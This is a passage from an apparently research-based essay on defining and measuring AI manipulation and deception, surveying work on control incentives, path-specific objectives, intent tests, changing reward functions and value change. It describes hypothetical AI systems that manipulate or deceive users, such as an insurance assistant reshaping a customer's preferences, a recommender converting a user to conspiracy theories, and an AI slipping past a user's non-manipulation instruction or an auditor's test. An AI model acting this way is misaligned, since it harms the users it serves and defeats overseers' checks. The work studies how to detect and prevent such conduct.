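Armstrong doesn't think an AI can avoid manipulation by staying ignorant. A capable AI will often know what we are going to decide and how to change it, and, like the AI butler mentioned earlier, it often can't avoid influencing the decision. He therefore proposes a kind of indifference, in which the AI may know how its acts affect our decisions but must not consider that effect when choosing how to act.

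One commenter objected that knowledge can matter by itself. If you hand a child a gun that looks like a water pistol, knowing it is real, you are responsible for the deaths even though the child pulls the trigger. Similarly, a butler that serves eggs because they are cheaper, knowing they will lead to nuclear war, is indifferent in Armstrong's sense but has still done something terrible. Armstrong agreed with another commenter that saving the world would be a good reason to influence Petrov. Indifference is therefore at most a way to avoid manipulating people, and an AI would need other rules to behave well.

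### Control incentives

Armstrong left the exact meaning of indifference open. One way to make it precise is to ask what a system could gain by changing someone. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, which are causal models that include variables for the system's decision and the utility it tries to maximise. In the paper's example of a recommender system, the posts it shows affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect how often the user clicks.

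Suppose the insurance assistant earns one point whenever a customer buys plan C, and it can send her one of three messages. The table gives made-up probabilities that she buys C after each message.

| Message | If her preferences stayed the same | With the message's effect on her preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A list of prices | 20% | 20% |
| An advert for C | 30% | 30% |
| Articles that play down large bills | 25% | 60% |

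The best policy for the assistant is to send the articles. To find out whether it gains by changing her preferences, we keep every other effect of the articles and set her preferences to what they would have been after the price list. Her chance of buying C falls from 60 to 25 percent, so the assistant has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive on her preferences. In general, a system has this incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, some decision d gives

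E[U<sub>X(d)</sub>] ≠ E[U]

given what the system knows when it decides. U is the system's score under the optimal policy. U<sub>X(d)</sub> is the score if X alone took the value that d would have given it.

A designer can often rule out the incentive without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that the incentive can exist only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through X to the utility. They also prove that for any diagram with such a path, some choice of numbers creates the incentive. But the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. The path through the woman's preferences looks the same whether the articles raise sales by 35 points or by a tenth of a point.

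The recommender has such a path through the user's opinions. If emotional users click more predictably, it can get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring it instead on the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. The posts can still change the user's opinions, but the changed opinions no longer affect the score. This works only if the model accurately describes the original user. One way to ensure this is to train the model on posts that people saw one at a time, before earlier posts could influence them.

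### Removing the incentive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this into a general method. It calls a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to write down what we want it to be and deliberate interference could easily do damage. The method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action. With the price list as the default, the insurance assistant's scores come from the middle column of the table, so it sends the advert.

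Their simplest test is a game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with the path-specific objective treats the person as still standing there whatever it does, so it goes the long way. If a random move makes it knock the person in by accident, it then takes the short way. This is close to what Armstrong asked for, since the agent responds to where the person is but never moves the person in order to score.

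The assistant's case also shows how the method can fail. Suppose the articles contain a better link to plan C, so that 35 percent of customers would buy it even with unchanged preferences. The articles now have a higher path-specific score than the advert, so the assistant sends them. They make the woman stop caring about large bills, even though the assistant had no incentive to change her preferences, and she is as likely to buy C as before.

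Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised this objection in 2021 and described how a system might behave as if it still had the incentive. No real customer both reads the articles and keeps her old preferences, so the assistant has to estimate how likely such a customer would be to buy C. Suppose readers also learn a lot about monthly prices. In the sales records, this knowledge and the new preferences always appear together, so the assistant may attribute all the extra sales to the knowledge. It will then predict a 60 percent chance of a sale even with the old preferences held fixed, and send the articles for the same reason as before.

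Farquhar and colleagues accept that removing the incentive isn't enough. The delicate part must also be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but survives being used as a hammer. They suggest political preferences may be fairly stable, because they already withstand pressure from many directions, but say that stability is hard to prove.

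The paper's own simulation of a recommender was not stable. It had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective reduced preference drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some. This is good evidence that the method removes one cause of preference change, though it comes from a simulation whose designers chose how preferences change.

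### Would it have acted otherwise?

A system may also have an incentive without acting on it. Carroll and colleagues list several possible reasons, such as too little data or training that settled on a worse strategy. To say why a system did what it did, we need a definition of intent.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that you intend an effect if you wouldn't have acted without it. To test this, they hold the effect fixed and ask whether another act would then have been at least as good. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, develop the same test for AI systems. In its simplest form, a system intends an outcome of act a if there is another act b such that

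expected score of b, with the outcome fixed as a would leave it ≥ expected score of a

The assistant that ticks C in advance and earns a point per sale averages 0.6 points when it ticks the box and 0.2 when it leaves the box empty. If sales were fixed at the higher level either way, it would also average 0.6 with the box empty. It had no other reason to tick the box, so it intended the sales. Now suppose the assistant earns a point for every form with no blank fields and nothing for sales. Guaranteeing the sales wouldn't raise its score for leaving the box empty, so it ticks C without intending anyone to buy it.

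The same test applies to the true fact about the clinic. An assistant rewarded only for answering questions correctly would still mention the clinic if the sale were certain, while one rewarded only for sales would have no reason to. The earlier logical definition of influence couldn't distinguish these two assistants because it required only that the influencer know the effect.

The simple test fails when someone has several reasons to act, each enough on its own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and who gains equally from each death. If Rufus were sure to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so neither death seems intended when considered alone. They therefore treat a set of outcomes as sure to happen anyway, and look for a smallest set that would remove the motive. Here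 that set contains both deaths, so Louis intended both.

What someone intends also depends on which alternative we compare their act with. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays 1,000 dollars and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with taking another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her. An auditor assessing an assistant's intent therefore has to choose an alternative for comparison, just as an auditor measuring its influence has to choose a baseline.

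Ward and colleagues found a further problem with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a particular outcome, which requires that outcome to be the best possible one. A video app's recommender, for example, might score highest when a viewer falls asleep with the app running. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends the viewing only when the viewer is asleep, although it can't make anyone fall asleep. Ward and colleagues' definition applies to each situation separately and excludes those in which the outcome would have happened anyway. By this definition, the assistant in the ticked-box example intentionally caused the purchases of the 40 people in every 100 who switched to C, but not those of the 20 who would have bought it regardless.

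Intent in this sense requires the same path of arrows as a control incentive, so a system can't intend a purchase that has no effect on its score. But intent alone doesn't make influence manipulative. In Ward and colleagues' main example, a recommender can keep a viewer watching with either videos that match the viewer's taste or addictive ones, and both earn the same score. Ward and colleagues show that the recommender intends the viewing when it uses addictive videos. By the same reasoning, it also intends the viewing when it shows people what they like.

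### Testing intent from behaviour

It is hard to tell what effects an AI system expects its actions to have. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version of the test, in which we guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes its behavior. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always finds the best policy, however we change its situation, and switches policies only when the new one is better for it.

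Researchers tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to treat it alone. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests it gave the first answer to get the user to call for help.

In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user how to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence, which was meant to change only what the user knew, also made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for or give more weight to avoiding harm.

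The same difficulty would affect a test of the insurance assistant. An auditor could tell the assistant that the woman has already bought C and see whether it stops promoting the plan. But most honest assistants would also stop comparing plans for someone who has just bought one. A better test would keep the conversation the same and change only whether the operator earns anything from the sale.

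### Deception without a false sentence

Francis Rhys Ward and other researchers had already used intent to define deception. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. System S deceives person T about a statement if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes the statement and it is false, and
3. S does not believe it.

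Here, someone believes a statement if they act as they would after observing that it was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false. This definition depends only on behaviour, so we can apply it to an AI without deciding whether it has a mind. Suppose an assistant tells customers that the chance of a hospital stay is one in ten, but uses one in five to calculate the operator's own costs. It therefore doesn't believe the figure it gives to customers.

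Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. A defender is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. An opponent wants to attack only a weak defender, but sees only whether the defender retreats. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for holding its ground when strong or retreating when weak. A weak defender that retreats is attacked and scores 1, while one that holds its ground avoids the attack and scores 2. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak defender would retreat and score 3. It therefore holds its ground to prevent the attack, deceiving the opponent about its strength without making any statement.

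In the insurance case, an assistant paid for sales deceives the woman if it lies about her risk. It also deceives her if it tells her only the truths that favour C and she concludes that C's hospital bill is like B's. An assistant that itself relies on a wrong estimate of her risk has made a mistake but hasn't deceived her.

The first condition, however, concerns her decision, not where her false belief came from. Suppose she already believes, through no fault of the assistant, that C covers dental care, and would not buy it otherwise. The assistant knows she is wrong and sells her C by mentioning the clinic. All three conditions hold, so by this definition the assistant has deceived her about dental care, though in ordinary speech we would probably say it took advantage of her mistake.

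### Four axes, and definitions without intent

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation along four axes rather than by a single test: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An assistant that learned to nag during training illustrates all four. It has an incentive to nag, because customers who give in raise its score. It also has intent if it would stop nagging when that no longer affected sales. The nagging is hardly covert, since customers can see it, though they may not know that an insurer is paying for it. The harm to a woman who prefers A is about 200 dollars, plus the annoyance.

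An incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A system with random settings, for example, has a tiny chance of behaving very manipulatively without any incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn, which makes them worth removing. Covertness matters because people can't resist or consent to influence they don't know about. Asking people whether a system changed their behaviour is unreliable, because they may misjudge what influenced them or say yes simply because they were asked. Judging harm also requires a baseline, and some influence may be both manipulative and beneficial, such as a default that increases organ donation.

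Many current definitions include an aim. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a goal, and Akbulut and colleagues require "deliberately" getting around a person's ability to reason. Carroll and colleagues attribute a weaker requirement to Marcia Baron, that the manipulator intends some result and is reckless about how to get it. This is close to Klenk's view that manipulators are indifferent to whether their methods reveal reasons. Armstrong's indifference is almost the opposite, because it concerns the result rather than the method.

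Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, gives a definition that does not require intent. It covers subtle, covert influence by an AI system on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs, without the user's full awareness. She argues that data providers, developers and operators all shape what a system does, so it can mislead users even if none of these parties meant it to. She adds that the influence may build up over many conversations and reach many people at once. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, similarly classify research on deceptive systems by the harm it could do rather than by the researchers' motives, as biosafety levels do for germs.

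Leaving out intent makes a definition easier to apply, but the definition can then cover far too much. Such a definition would include an AI butler that served Petrov porridge by chance, because the butler influenced his decision subtly and without his awareness. Cheong looks at outcomes to find out how such effects arise. A broad definition may be fine for that purpose, but a law that banned everything it covers would be unworkable.

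I think intent matters most for predicting what happens after someone intervenes. If an assistant ticks C because of a fault in the form, fixing the form solves the problem. If it ticks C to sell C and the operator removes the tick, we should expect it to try another way to sell C, such as listing it first.

### The good teacher

Not all deliberate influence is bad. One of Armstrong's commenters pointed out that we pay therapists, fitness instructors and teachers to change us. Steven Byrnes makes a stronger objection in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He likes much about the idea of an AI that gives us relevant information without optimising for what we end up wanting. But he hopes to use advanced AI to discover important, unintuitive truths and explain them to us, and he doubts that it could do this without caring whether we understood.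 He would prefer something like a "disagreeable nerd" that notices where we are confused and works out how to correct us.

Sahbane and colleagues' second game illustrates the problem. One player knows a number and the other has to guess it. The first player scores mainly when the guess is right, but in one round out of ten it can score more by causing a particular wrong guess. A path-specific objective that ignores all influence on the guesser prevents the deception, but the first player then has no reason to send a useful signal and learns nothing. The player learned to report the number truthfully when they instead used a "shield", which allows influence on the guesser but rejects any strategy that meets the definition of deception. The shield had to check every possible situation, which is practical in a game this small but probably not in a conversation.

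This suggests that we can let a system aim at a person's understanding without letting it aim at a particular choice. Suppose the insurance assistant is scored on whether the woman can correctly work out what each plan would cost her, with and without a hospital stay. Her understanding affects what she buys, but no path leads from the assistant's decision through her purchase to its score, so the assistant has no control incentive on the purchase. It also passes the test for intent. If she were certain to buy A but still didn't understand the plans, it would keep explaining, whereas an assistant that aimed to get her to buy A would stop.

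The separation depends on how the operator measures understanding. If customers pass only when they agree that C is the best value, the score again depends on their verdict. Scoring their satisfaction with the explanation has a similar problem, because people may be more satisfied when they hear what they already believed. The choice of questions also matters, since a test that covers monthly prices and clinics but not hospital bills would reward the assistant for teaching just the facts that favor C.

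Even a fair test does not resolve Byrnes's deeper worry that beliefs and desires are entangled. A woman who learns what a hospital stay costs may come to dread it, and then weigh the same bill more heavily than before. The assistant did not aim at that change, but it could have predicted it. Several explanations might teach her the costs equally well and leave her with different fears. An assistant scored on her understanding would have no reason to prefer any of them.

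## Influence that changes what a person wants

In act 8, the assistant directly changes what the woman in the insurance case wants, whereas an honest explanation may do so as a side effect. Over months, the assistant teaches her to care more about a low monthly price and less about large bills, and she then buys plan C.

By the day she buys, she may believe nothing false about the plans. All three are still on the list, and she wants C. A definition that measures the result against her preferences must specify whether to use her old or new ones. Under her old preferences, C is worse than A by an expected 200 dollars. Under her new ones, which count each dollar of a hospital bill as half a dollar, C is better by 300. Whether Act 8 left her worse or better off therefore depends on which preferences are used, and the assistant caused them to change.

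Definitions that depend on identifying a faulty state of mind have a similar problem, because nobody has a test for how much a large bill should bother a person.

### A reward that the system can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds preference change to the Markov decision process, a standard model of an AI that acts over time. In the standard model, the system starts in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state with certain probabilities and receives a reward. It looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the greatest expected total reward. The reward function is fixed, which assumes that the wishes it describes never change.

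The new version adds the person's cognitive state, θ. The chances of the next state s′ and the next cognitive state θ′ depend on the present ones and on the system's action a:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′), so a system that can change a person's cognitive state can also change the reward function used to evaluate it. A person in one cognitive state can also evaluate what happens while they are in another, much as a sober person can have views about what friends should let them do when drunk.

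θ covers beliefs, moods and appetites as well as preferences, because current methods of learning a reward from people's feedback can't reliably separate them. Someone who turns down a second breakfast might then seem to have new preferences. Carroll and colleagues find this odd but leave the boundary open. They also doubt that anyone could recover a single "true" reward function behind the changing ones, or that there is one.

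A policy π influences the person's reward function in this model if

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π<sub>noop</sub>)

where π<sub>noop</sub> is the policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is best under it has this effect. This is broader than the control incentive of Everitt and colleagues because it includes side effects. If the assistant sends the woman articles only because they contain a better link, and the articles happen to change her preferences, it has an incentive to influence her in the new sense but no control incentive.

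### One woman, two selves

Suppose the woman worries about hospital bills and would like the assistant to coach her out of it. The coaching works, but once she is relaxed, she finds the coaching tiresome and wants to be left alone. After a year without coaching, the worry returns. The table shows how her worried self and her relaxed self each score a year of coaching and a year alone.

| | A year of coaching | A year alone |
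|---|---|---|
| Worried self | 4 | 0 |
| Relaxed self | −6 | 2 |

She starts out worried, and the assistant plans for four years. If her worried self scores all four years, the best policy is to coach her every year, for a total of 16. If her relaxed self scores them, the best policy is never to coach her, for a total of 8.

If both selves count, and each scores the years she lives through, the best policy is to coach her in years one and three and leave her alone in years two and four, which gives 4 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 12. Coaching her every year would give 4 − 6 − 6 − 6 = −14, and never coaching her 0. The best policy therefore depends on whether the earlier self, the later self or both count. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" when no policy is best for every self the person could become.

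We could instead score the whole period by what she wants at the end, but the assistant controls what that is. If it coaches her for three years and leaves her alone in the fourth, she ends up worried and gives the period 12 points. If it also coaches her in the fourth year, she ends up relaxed and gives the period −24. The assistant therefore gets its best score by leaving her alone in the fourth year, so that she is worried when she scores the period.

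The same thing happens in an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man longs to be a poet but would dislike the life if he had it. If his final self is the judge, the best policy is to push him into poetry until the last step and then stop.

### Eight objectives

The paper compares eight ways to decide whose scores count. The table applies them to the woman's four years.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Best policy here | Main weakness |
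|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each year's own self | Coach in years 1 and 3 | Favours turning people into selves who are easier to please |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Coach for three years, then stop | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Coach every year | Can lock in early wishes |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have had without the assistant | Coach every year | Can't use improvements that only the assistant makes possible |
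| Constrained real-time reward | Each year's own self, but the assistant may not change her | Never coach | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The present self, one year at a time | Coach in years 1 and 3 | Overlooks later harm |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers correct | Coach every year, or never | Somebody has to choose the self |
| ParetoUD | Every self, each with a veto | Never coach | Often permits only doing nothing |

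The paper proposes ParetoUD, which first discards any policy that some self would rate below doing nothing. From the rest, it picks a policy that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. Here the relaxed self vetoes all coaching, so ParetoUD selects doing nothing. It likewise selects doing nothing in four of the paper's five examples (for a news recommender, this means showing ordinary news). ParetoUD allows influence that every self welcomes, but a tutor or a therapist who had to meet this standard might rarely be able to start.

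The other seven can all lead to a policy that at least one self would rate below doing nothing. The paper's main example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At each step, Bob's original self gives 10 points for doing nothing and −100 for showing him conspiracy theories. The self he would become gives −100 for doing nothing and 100 for the theories. Under real-time reward, converting him scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one. Over two steps, that totals 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three, it totals 100, compared with 30, so the AI converts him.

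A theorem extends this to a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible selves and can't return to the first after changing. If the second self would give a higher long-run average score, real-time reward always creates an incentive to influence the person once the system plans far enough ahead. Planning over short periods doesn't solve the problem. In another of the examples, a recommender that looks one step ahead will always serve clickbait, because the user's disillusionment comes later.

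These objectives resemble methods already in use. Recommenders that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to final reward, because people compare answers after reading them, and an answer that flatters or misleads the rater can win the comparison.

Diana is the most difficult case for any formula. She is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will want once she is energised. Her scores are the same as Bob's, but many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana (although nudging her might be paternalistic). A rule based only on the scores and the possible changes can't treat Bob and Diana differently, so we need something else to decide which self to trust.

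Changing Bob's scores wouldn't settle the conflict. If his original self had given the conversion −10,000, his later self could reply with a larger number, and so on without end. Adding up scores also assumes that different selves use the same scale, which philosophers dispute. And the scores rate actions, not the move from one self to another, so Bob can't directly say in this model that he would hate to become such a person. The examples and their numbers were chosen to show that each objective can fail, which they do, but they don't show how often real systems fail in these ways.

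### Had the system done nothing

Max Harms's stopgap, mentioned earlier, compares a person's values with what they would be under a "null policy", in which the AI does nothing. Harms rates the similarity of these two sets of values from 0 to 1, then multiplies it by how much the AI empowers the person to get the AI's score. An AI that cuts the similarity in half loses half its score, whatever caused the change. This lowers the score for act 8, but Harms admits that it also lowers the score of an AI that discusses the history of philosophy with someone.

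In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied in the comments that the comparison concerns only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. For example, the AI may tell Harms that a store is closed, which changes his plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then added a note that his objection might have been overstated.

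This helps with many ordinary cases. When the woman learns that plan C would leave her 5,000 dollars to pay, she learns a fact about the plan, which needn't change how much she minds a bill. But a true story about a family that went bankrupt might change that, and so might the pig stories, which could also be true. Harms accepts this result and says he worries about an AI that warps his values with a series of facts.

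Harms's one exception is that the pig stories would be acceptable if they offset some other pressure and so kept him closer to the person he would have been without the AI. But a person without the AI would still be under other pressures. If insurers' adverts would have made the woman love low monthly prices by now, an assistant that shielded her from the adverts would move her away from the person she would have been without it, and by this standard it would be changing her values.

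### After ideal reflection

Another proposal is to ask what she would want after unlimited time to think in good conditions. As with choices, nobody can observe the result of such reflection, and there may be no definite result. One reason is that the order in which people learn things may matter. A comment on Byrnes's post imagines experiences that shift how much someone cares about cats compared with dogs, where later ones have less effect. Suppose each has half the effect of the one before. Two experiences that favour cats, followed by two that favour dogs, move the person by

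½ + ¼ − ⅛ − 1/16 = 9/16

towards cats. In the opposite order, the same four experiences move them 9/16 towards dogs. If values are like this, "what she would want on reflection" is incomplete until somebody chooses an order, and the assistant may be the one who chooses.

### Approval before and after

Asking the person afterwards is the simplest standard, but it can be unreliable because the influence may have produced their approval. Byrnes notes that a brainwashed person would by definition be very happy to have been brainwashed. Similarly, the woman may sincerely thank the assistant for act 8. In a satisfaction survey, the most complete changes would then appear to be the most successful.

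One commenter describes, with low confidence, a proposal from the research group ARC Theory that tries to solve this problem. The AI would judge each action by what all the person's possible future selves would think of it, including the selves that would result from its other options. Suppose it could show someone an advert so persuasive that they would want the world full of paperclips. The self who had seen the advert would be delighted, but most of the others would be horrified, so the AI wouldn't show it. The difficulty is how to weigh the selves. If the AI could make a thousand versions of the advert and had only one way to stay silent, most of the selves would want paperclips, and a simple count would favour showing an advert.

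Byrnes thinks people should ideally judge a change in what they want before it happens. Some commenters point out that we already do this when we hire a therapist or a life coach. Act 8 fails this test if nobody asked the woman. In the four-year example, the worried woman's first year of coaching passes because she wanted it.

But people who consent to being influenced are partly predicting how they will feel about it later, and they can be wrong. Another commenter replied that a fair number of people agree to coaching or therapy and later feel that the coach or therapist manipulated them. Relying only on what people wanted beforehand can also keep them from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. If the chatbot keeps serving those preferences, it will encourage the patterns even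 when he would otherwise have come to question them.

The researcher Abram Demski looks for a standard in how people regard their own future opinions. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that if I learn that I will later give a statement X probability p, I should give it probability p now:

P<sub>now</sub>(X | P<sub>later</sub>(X) = p) = p

This fails for some foreseeable changes. I shouldn't adopt the opinions I will have when drunk, and next month I will know less about today's lunch. Demski calls a way of revising opinions legitimate if the person can trust its results as the principle requires. Some people refuse heroin even though they predict that they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in what they want as legitimate. The definition describes this trust well but leaves out what justifies it, and Demski expects the full answer to be as complex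 as human values.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Nora Ammann judges a change in values by how it happens and leaves open whether the new values are better than the old ones. Her *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) argues that human values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect those values. AI should therefore avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. The locked-in chatbot that serves Charlie's first preferences would break this rule by preventing legitimate changes.

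Ammann develops the idea in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* with three examples of people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something about jazz, so he goes to concerts and listens closely for weeks until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommender system keeps suggesting and becomes obsessed.

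Daniel's change seems fine and Elsa's doesn't, though both end up with the same taste. Ammann suggests the difference is how far each directed the change and could slow, stop or reverse it. Finley's case is unclear. Nobody forced the videos on Finley, but Finley didn't go looking for jazz either, and the company chose its algorithm mainly to make money.

Act 8 resembles Finley's case if the woman can see what the assistant is doing and turn it off, and is closer to Elsa's if she can't. An auditor could check some of this without deciding how much anyone should fear a hospital bill. However, one reader said some worthwhile changes are like crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann accepts that her standard would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, but she thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much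 worse.

### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes's post is more pessimistic about all such standards. Its argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People intuitively treat a person's wants as a starting point with no cause behind it. When we learn of a cause, such as a hormone that makes us hungry, the want feels less like our own free choice.
2. We call people manipulated when the causes of their action lead back to someone else's will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we see the press as Bob's doing.
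3. In fact, every want has causes. Even our deepest desires depend on our biology and circumstances.
4. A very capable AI will tend to end up with true beliefs, with concepts that match the world, and with goals tied to those concepts. The better it can predict people, the less sense it can make of a will that nothing causes.
5. The existing alternatives don't separate manipulation from good counsel in a way that engineers could build into the kind of AI Byrnes has in mind.

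Byrnes's "current guess" is that manipulation has no "True Name" that would help make AI safe. "True Name" is John Wentworth's term for a precise definition of a concept that still holds when a powerful system optimises against it. Byrnes makes the same guess about corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

An obvious objection to the fourth premise is that people keep using the idea of free will even when they know that wants have causes. Byrnes answers that the moon seems to follow us as we walk at night, but someone who sees it that way can still calculate lunar trajectories for NASA, because the calculations don't use the illusion. Similarly, an AI might keep an intuitive idea of manipulation but ignore it when planning how to change someone's mind. People who become good at influencing others tend to call what they do "inspiration" or "charismatic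 leadership", and an AI could describe its own conduct in similarly favorable terms.

Several commenters questioned the first two premises. One described deception without mentioning free will: one agent tells another something false or incomplete, the other forms a wrong belief and acts on it, and the first gets what it wanted. Byrnes replied that individual examples needn't mention free will, but that a lifetime of thinking in those terms shapes our whole idea of manipulation. Another commenter said that Byrnes was discarding a useful concept along with a muddled one, because we can define wanting something as steering towards it, as a thermostat steers towards a temperature. Byrnes agreed that precise concepts of this kind exist alongside the muddled one.

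After that exchange, the argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. That premise is supported by a review of proposals, not a proof, so a better proposal could overturn it. It is also more convincing for wants than for beliefs. The previous section's definition of deception needs no uncaused will because it compares what someone believes with what is true, but Act 8 allows no similar comparison.

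### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth argues that a precise notion of non-manipulation probably exists because any general intelligence may need one. Hard problems break down into smaller ones, so a natural design gives each part to a separate solver. One solver might do its part more easily by overwriting another's goal. If solvers did this all the time, the system could never finish a complicated plan. A general intelligence built this way must therefore have some means of stopping its parts from manipulating each other. Wentworth calls the argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it suggests that the notion exists but doesn't define it.

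Byrnes tested this with the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wet wool sweater. A solver whose only goal was to dry the sweater might put it in a very hot dryer, ruin it and delete the goal of looking nice. Byrnes thinks people don't do this because they don't have separate solvers. They work on one part of a plan while keeping the rest in mind, as they would when looking at one part of a large painting. The only lesson for an AI designer is that the AI should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind, which many people already treat as the default plan.

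A commenter then argued that the drying solver would be more likely to seize attention from the other goals, as happens when people get caught up in a subtask and forget its purpose. Byrnes answered that people later notice this failure and learn from it. Someone else pointed out that even a person who works on one thing at a time has to avoid manipulating their later self. When we need to buy food, we may set a reminder, but we don't seriously consider making ourselves vomit so that we will be hungrier and buy more.

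Even if Wentworth is right, the notion might not settle act 8. A solver inside a larger system has a goal that the system gave it, and the other solvers only have to leave that goal alone. People, however, are often still finding out what they want. Byrnes makes a related point about an AI that wants only paperclips. It would avoid having its goal changed, because it would then make fewer paperclips, but it would not learn from this how a person's goals can change for the better.

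### Surviving optimisation and being useful

One commenter agreed with Byrnes that the problem is "not solvable in the limit" but thought people could solve it well enough in practice. A user could tell an AI not to do anything the user would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases so the user could decide.

Another commenter doubted that this would work with an AI that also wanted something else, such as a future full of pink ponies. It could look for ways of talking to its user that served that goal and that the user, by then, wouldn't call manipulation. It might also keep the user from ever asking the question that would expose it. The first commenter replied that an AI that truly wanted to follow the instruction wouldn't look for ways around it. The two commenters had different kinds of AI in mind, and how useful a definition is depends a great deal on which kind we have.

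Byrnes limits the argument to a hypothetical AI that works like a human brain, understands people very well, and has strong goals of its own, and declines to comment on language models. A definition may therefore still be useful to a regulator who wants to know whether an insurer paid for months of articles about low monthly prices.

The limit can still matter for ordinary systems. Suppose an operator trains the insurance assistant to sell C and deducts points whenever an auditor's test detects a change in the customer's values. Training then rewards the assistant for any helpful change that the test misses, and may produce one even if the assistant understands very little about people. The test would be more reliable if the operator used it only to check the assistant after training.

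A rule from another commenter could serve for such a check. An AI may change someone's plans if it is honest about what it expects to happen, but it must ask before changing their preferences. The commenter would probably let an AI make him enjoy salads more than burgers, but would want it to ask first. By this rule, the assistant may tell the woman what a hospital stay costs without asking, but it needs her permission before it tries to make her worry less about the bill. The auditor can look for that permission in the records and should also read how the assistant asked for it.

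## Experiments that measure manipulation by AI

To measure manipulation, researchers have to turn a definition into something they can count, such as the manipulative tactics in an AI system's replies or the people who change their minds after talking to it. Google DeepMind counted both in its March 2026 study of 10,101 people, and the two counts did not rise and fall together.

### Process harm and outcome harm

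In that study, Akbulut and colleagues used a definition from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. An AI output is manipulative if

1. it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences,
2. it works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and
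3. it is likely to undermine the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making.

Rationally persuasive outputs also meet the first condition, but they work through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Coercion is a separate category. None of the three conditions involves intent, so we can apply them to a chatbot's reply without knowing the chatbot's aim.

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two harms. Process harm is the wrong of manipulating someone at all, because manipulation fails to respect a person's ability to decide. Outcome harm is the damage that follows, as when an AI convinces someone that they have no friends and that person then hurts themselves. A failed guilt trip does only process harm, while honest persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm, for example if it gets someone to feed a child a nutritious meal containing something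 the child is allergic to.

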